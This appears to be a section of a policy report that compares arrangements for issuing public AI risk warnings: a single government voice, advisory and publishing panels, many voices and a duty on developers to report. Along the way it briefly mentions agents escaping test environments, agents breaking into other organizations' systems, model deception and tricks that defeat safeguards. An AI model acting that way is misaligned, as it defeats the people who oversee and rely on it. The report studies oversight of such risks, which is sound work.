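Unlike an earthquake forecast, a public warning about a software flaw can help someone cause the harm it describes. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) describes in a letter how AI uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites run on. Governments and companies took their sites offline to repair the flaws. Testing and installing repairs across connected systems can take weeks or months, according to the letter, so a complete notice on the first day could help attackers for that long. Whoever issues an AI warning can still follow the earthquake practice of stating the danger, the period and the precaution at once, as long as they leave out the method of attack.

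### One government voice

A single agency can keep staff on duty at all hours, maintain contacts in hospitals and power companies, and answer to legislators when it gets something wrong. Governments can also issue warnings jointly, so that organizations in different countries get the same advice. On June 22, 2026, six cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued one statement urging leaders to act on AI's effect on cyber risk, according to Tega Cay Sun's *The World's Top Spy Agencies Just Issued an Unprecedented Warning About AI* (2026).

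The most prominent American proposal of this kind appeared in August 2026 in the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. The article has no byline, but the writer mentions having led CISA from 2021 to 2025, which was Easterly's job. She wants the federal government to convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the labs and top intelligence and security officials. The council would examine incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was.

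Each meeting would produce a classified assessment for one senior White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or raise the gravest risks with the president. Easterly says the plan would need no new agency or law. She modeled it on a collaboration she built at CISA, in which rival companies shared information about threats.

The council would fill a gap, because its members would have to judge whether several small signs pointed to something larger, and nobody at OpenAI had that job before the July break-in. But it would warn the White House, not the public. The labs would help write the assessment, and a president who disliked the council could end it as easily as he had created it. A government also needs its own experts to question what the labs tell it. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary in Federal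 News Network, argues that the United States is losing those experts.

Letting only one official speak to the public is most dangerous when that official is wrong. If the White House official decided to reassure people, secrecy rules would keep scientists who disagreed from saying so publicly.

### A panel that advises a government issuer

With both California's earthquake council and the EU's AI panel, scientists assess the danger and officials decide what to publish. The officials know more about hospitals than the scientists do and have a mandate to act.

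Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the most detailed plan for doing this with AI models that developers use internally. It borrows from the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A report would go through three stages:

1. A "finder," such as a lab's own testers, an outside researcher or a government evaluator, reports a dangerous ability, a sign of lost control, a security breach or a failure of training.
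2. A government clearinghouse sorts reports by severity and checks whether the same problem has appeared at other labs.
3. One of four expert groups responds, following a plan written in advance. The groups cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models.

The second stage is the most valuable. If the same trick defeats the safeguards of two companies' models in one month, the clearinghouse would know about both cases, even if each company knew only about its own. The expert groups would be independent of the lab that sent the report, and staff from other labs could join only under rules barring them from cases in which they have an interest.

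Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could receive the reports and CAISI could do the technical work. Neither can currently require labs to report, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot. Labs would publish test results and incident counts, but the most serious cases would go to the National Security Council. The plan therefore covers how to observe and assess a danger better than how to decide whether to tell the public.

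Mehta acknowledges that the industry might capture the clearinghouse, or that the government might use it to spy on labs, demand secret access to their models or punish labs that have fallen out of favor. Its precise-looking risk scores might also give false assurance. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials use the data and an expiry date, after which the system would end unless legislators renew it.

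An advisory panel also has no way to tell the public when the issuer misstates or ignores its advice, a weakness exposed at Bombay Beach in 2016.

### A panel that publishes its own assessment

If the panel publishes directly, its figures reach the public unchanged and no minister can delay them. The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of many independent research groups. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of an AI version but expected it to face commercial and geopolitical pressure. They also saw a conflict between protecting such a body from that pressure and including enough governments and companies to make it legitimate.

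The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would be a poor model for urgent warnings. Its full assessments take years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. An AI panel would need a small group on call that could publish a one-page warning within a day.

Nobody elects such a panel, and its members may know little about the burden a warning would place on a hospital or a bank. They could limit their statements to the hazard and leave instructions to the responsible agencies, as the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting advised. But a frightening number with no advice would leave people unsure how to prepare, like the caregiver in Japan.

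### Many voices with a common format

In 2016 the US Geological Survey's separate notice exposed the state's mistake. Several evaluators, universities and agencies could do the same for AI if they described incidents in the same way, and Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard reporting template. The EU currently requires serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to be reported within two, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm, and its definition excludes near misses. California's includes some deception by models even if nobody is hurt, so adding up the two sets of reports would be a poor way to tell whether the danger was growing.

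Outsiders also notice problems that companies' tools miss. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, and automated monitors detected the rest.

Independent voices may all rely on data released by one developer, which would leave the public with several opinions based on a single source. The workshop participants wanted companies to be able to send reports to a neutral body, neither governmental nor commercial. They pointed to aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports because airlines hesitated to give them to their regulator. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also calls for a dedicated organization for sharing security information, and notes that companies would need protection from antitrust and liability claims before they took part.

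Even with shared data, nobody in this arrangement has a duty to speak. Every group might reasonably assume that another would issue the warning.

### A duty on developers to publish

The developer usually has the evidence first, so it can give the earliest warning. Ortega (2025) proposed in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case," a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

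This definition is better than California's, which covers most kinds of incident only if they have caused harm. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, the first escape would be reportable even if it harmed nobody. The agency could then contain the incident, investigate its cause and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. But Ortega's plan covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to the July break-in. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal models too.

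*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from experts before SB 53, took a more cautious approach. It recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition of reportable events at first so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. Agencies could keep the reports confidential and pass anonymized findings to other companies.

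Both plans send the information to officials first. With publication as the default, a developer's notice would become public after a fixed period unless someone gave a good reason to withhold part of it. The deadline could depend on severity, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests a range from 24 hours to 15 days. Developers should also have to report what they learn later. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), EU law requires providers of AI systems to investigate serious incidents but does not specifically require them to report the results.

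Developers might respond by reporting less. Bommasani and colleagues warn that even mandatory reporting can have low compliance, as with bad reactions to vaccines. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a better example in European aviation, where the law requires reports but protects the people who make them from punishment and removes identifying details. Anonymity would be harder for AI, because readers could often guess which of a handful of companies was involved. Lower penalties for developers that report promptly and honestly would be more realistic.

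### How each arrangement handles three failures

Any of these arrangements can work when everyone is competent and honest. The table below tests them against the failures at L'Aquila and Bombay Beach, and against the problem of a developer being the first to know about a risk.

| Arrangement | An official falsely reassures people | The issuer garbles the panel's figures | A developer discovers an incident first |
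|---|---|---|---|
| One government voice | Nobody with official standing can contradict the statement. | There may be no separate panel figure to compare with the notice. | The public waits for the developer and then for the government. |
| Advisory panel | The panel knows better but cannot say so. | The panel complains in private and waits for a correction. | The panel can assess the incident if officials pass on the report. |
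| Publishing panel | The panel's own assessment contradicts the official. | The panel publishes its own figures, though journalists may still garble them. | The panel knows nothing without a legal right to the data. |
| Many voices | Several groups object, and people must decide whom to believe. | Readers can compare versions and spot the error. | Outsiders may learn nothing until the victim speaks. |
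| Duty on developers | Published incidents disprove "nothing happened" but not "there is no danger." | No panel checks the developer's figures. | The public hears by the deadline, if the developer is honest. |

No arrangement works well in all three cases. A publishing panel works well in the first two but badly in the third, which is the only case where a duty on developers works well.

The next table scores each arrangement from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), assuming that it operates alone.

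| Arrangement | Speed | Accuracy | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government voice | 3: one office decides, but its superiors may want to approve the text | 2: nobody outside the office checks its figures | 2: free of the developers' interests but not of the government's | 4: voters and legislators know whom to blame |
| Advisory panel | 2: two bodies act one after the other | 3: experts supply the figures, but another office rewrites them | 2: the issuer decides whether anyone hears the panel | 3: each body can blame the other, though written advice helps |
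| Publishing panel | 4: members need only one meeting | 4: experts write the text, though mostly from developers' data | 4: no official approves the text, but somebody appoints the members | 2: nobody elects the members or can easily sue them |
| Many voices | 3: they publish quickly but often get the evidence late | 3: they make more mistakes but correct one another | 4: nobody controls them all, but evaluators need developers' goodwill | 1: nobody is to blame for silence |
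| Duty on developers | 5: the developer has the facts first | 2: it can describe the event but has a motive to play down the danger | 1: the company reports on itself | 3: the state can impose penalties, but SB 53's are small |

If the four qualities count equally, the publishing panel scores highest, with 14 points out of 20. The advisory panel, which California chose for earthquakes and the EU for AI, scores lowest, with 10. These scores are judgments, and a government that cared most about accountability could reasonably prefer a single voice.

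That low score is easy to improve by letting the panel publish its assessment if the issuer hasn't done so by a deadline. The panel would then have most of a publishing panel's speed and independence, while a public agency would still issue most warnings and answer for them. Either kind of panel would have little to assess unless developers also had a duty to report.

### When the panel may speak alone

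Security researchers already use deadlines of this kind. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already using it. The maker gets advance notice but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

For AI warnings the period should be much shorter. An issuer might have 24 hours from receiving the panel's assessment, or two hours if people could protect themselves by acting immediately. It could publish the assessment, publish it with a different recommendation, or explain why it disagreed. If it did none of these, the panel would publish the hazard estimate under its own name. If a notice misquotes the panel, the panel should be able to correct it immediately. In 2016 the wrong magnitude stood for about three days, and this rule could have cut that to an hour or two.

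Officials might respond by asking the panel fewer questions. The panel therefore needs the power to start an assessment itself, as the EU's panel can. The deadline could also help a conscientious official, who could tell a reluctant minister that the figures would come out the next day anyway.

### Disagreement among the experts

The EU panel needs a simple majority to send an alert, which is a poor rule for unlikely disasters. Suppose 20 of its 60 members think a model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 40 think the chance is practically zero. A vote on whether the danger is real would fail by 40 to 20. But if every member's judgment deserves equal weight, the panel should put the chance at about 1%, which is high enough to justify many cheap precautions.

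A better rule would let a third of the members require publication. The notice would give both groups' estimates and reasons instead of the average, so readers could see how far apart the groups were. An official who wanted to reassure people could still quote only the 40 members, but the notice would also include the views of the other 20.

Central banks show that an institution can make internal disagreement public without losing its authority. When the US Federal Reserve announces an interest-rate decision, it names the members who voted against the decision and states what they preferred.

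### Who appoints the members and who pays

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, or soon will. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the later one by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the later report, has joined OpenAI. Neither move is evidence that their advice was biased, but a panel whose members hope for jobs at the labs would have trouble persuading the public that it was independent.

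Banning anyone with ties to an AI lab from the panel would leave too few experts. It would be more practical to publish members' shareholdings, keep them out of cases involving a recent employer, and make them wait a year or two before joining a developer. Mengesha recommends rotating the members of such a panel, which also limits how long any company can benefit from a friendly member. No single politician should choose most of the members. A governor, the legislature and scientific academies could each fill a third of the seats, with staggered terms.

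*AI Security Priorities* suggests membership fees as one way to fund an organization that shares security information. That could work for a service its members want, but a company could stop paying a panel that had embarrassed it. A compulsory levy is safer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and those companies can't withhold the money because they dislike a finding. The panel would need enough money for permanent staff. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years. There are far fewer frontier developers than companies covered by CISA, but a few professors working in their spare time still couldn't review the developers' reports properly.

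### Secrets

Some evidence will come from spies or will describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. A few panel members would therefore need security clearance. The government would be able to veto the release of details that could endanger people, but it should not be able to veto the alert level. If officials could classify the fact that a danger had risen, they could reduce any panel with the power to publish warnings to one that only gives advice.

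*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a useful procedure for deciding what researchers may withhold. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert decides. Its members sign a public log entry that lists the categories of withheld material and the date they will reconsider the decision. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to lift the restriction on time.

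Occasionally attackers could learn where to look from the log entry alone. The panel could then delay the entry for a few days while the software's maker prepared a fix, but a second committee should have to approve any extension. Otherwise an embarrassing notice could stay in preparation for months.

### Free speech and official titles

A Chinese-style monopoly on AI warnings would almost certainly violate the US First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security. A vague fear of public alarm would be a much weaker reason to silence a researcher.

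Federal weather law makes it a crime to pass off a fake forecast as an official one, but anyone may publish their own forecasts. A law on AI warnings could similarly protect the title "AI safety advisory" and leave Hubinger, METR and everyone else free to say what they think. Reporters could then check quickly whether an official advisory existed.

Free speech protections also limit what a government can force developers to say. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is reasonable. A state can probably require a company to publish when its agents broke into another organization and how many were involved. It would be harder to make the company publish its chief executive's estimate of the chance of extinction. The panel should therefore make the contested judgments,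 using facts that developers have to supply.

### Dangers that cross borders

An AI agent can do harm in a country whose government has no authority over the agent's developer, as happened in Australia's Medicare breach. Nuclear power posed the same problem in 1986, when the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster only after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents to any other country that could be affected.

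International health rules give a government 24 hours after assessing a possible international emergency to notify the World Health Organization. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the organization may share what it knows with other countries. This is very close to letting a panel issue an AI warning on its own after a deadline.

A similar treaty for AI would be hard to negotiate, because governments would have to reveal how advanced their models are. Mengesha also points out that nuclear and health agencies built trust over decades, while AI incidents are harder to classify and may leave less time to respond. Mehta instead proposes that national bodies use one reporting format and recognize each other's work, as bank supervisors do. The agencies behind the June cybersecurity statement could start this arrangement with the allies they already trust. But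 those allies don't include China, which produces some of the most capable open models.

Domestic laws could solve part of this problem without a treaty. California or the EU could require a developer whose agents had entered someone else's systems to notify the cybersecurity agency of every affected country at the same time as its own regulator. Each agency could then warn its own public without waiting for the developer's government to decide that the incident mattered.
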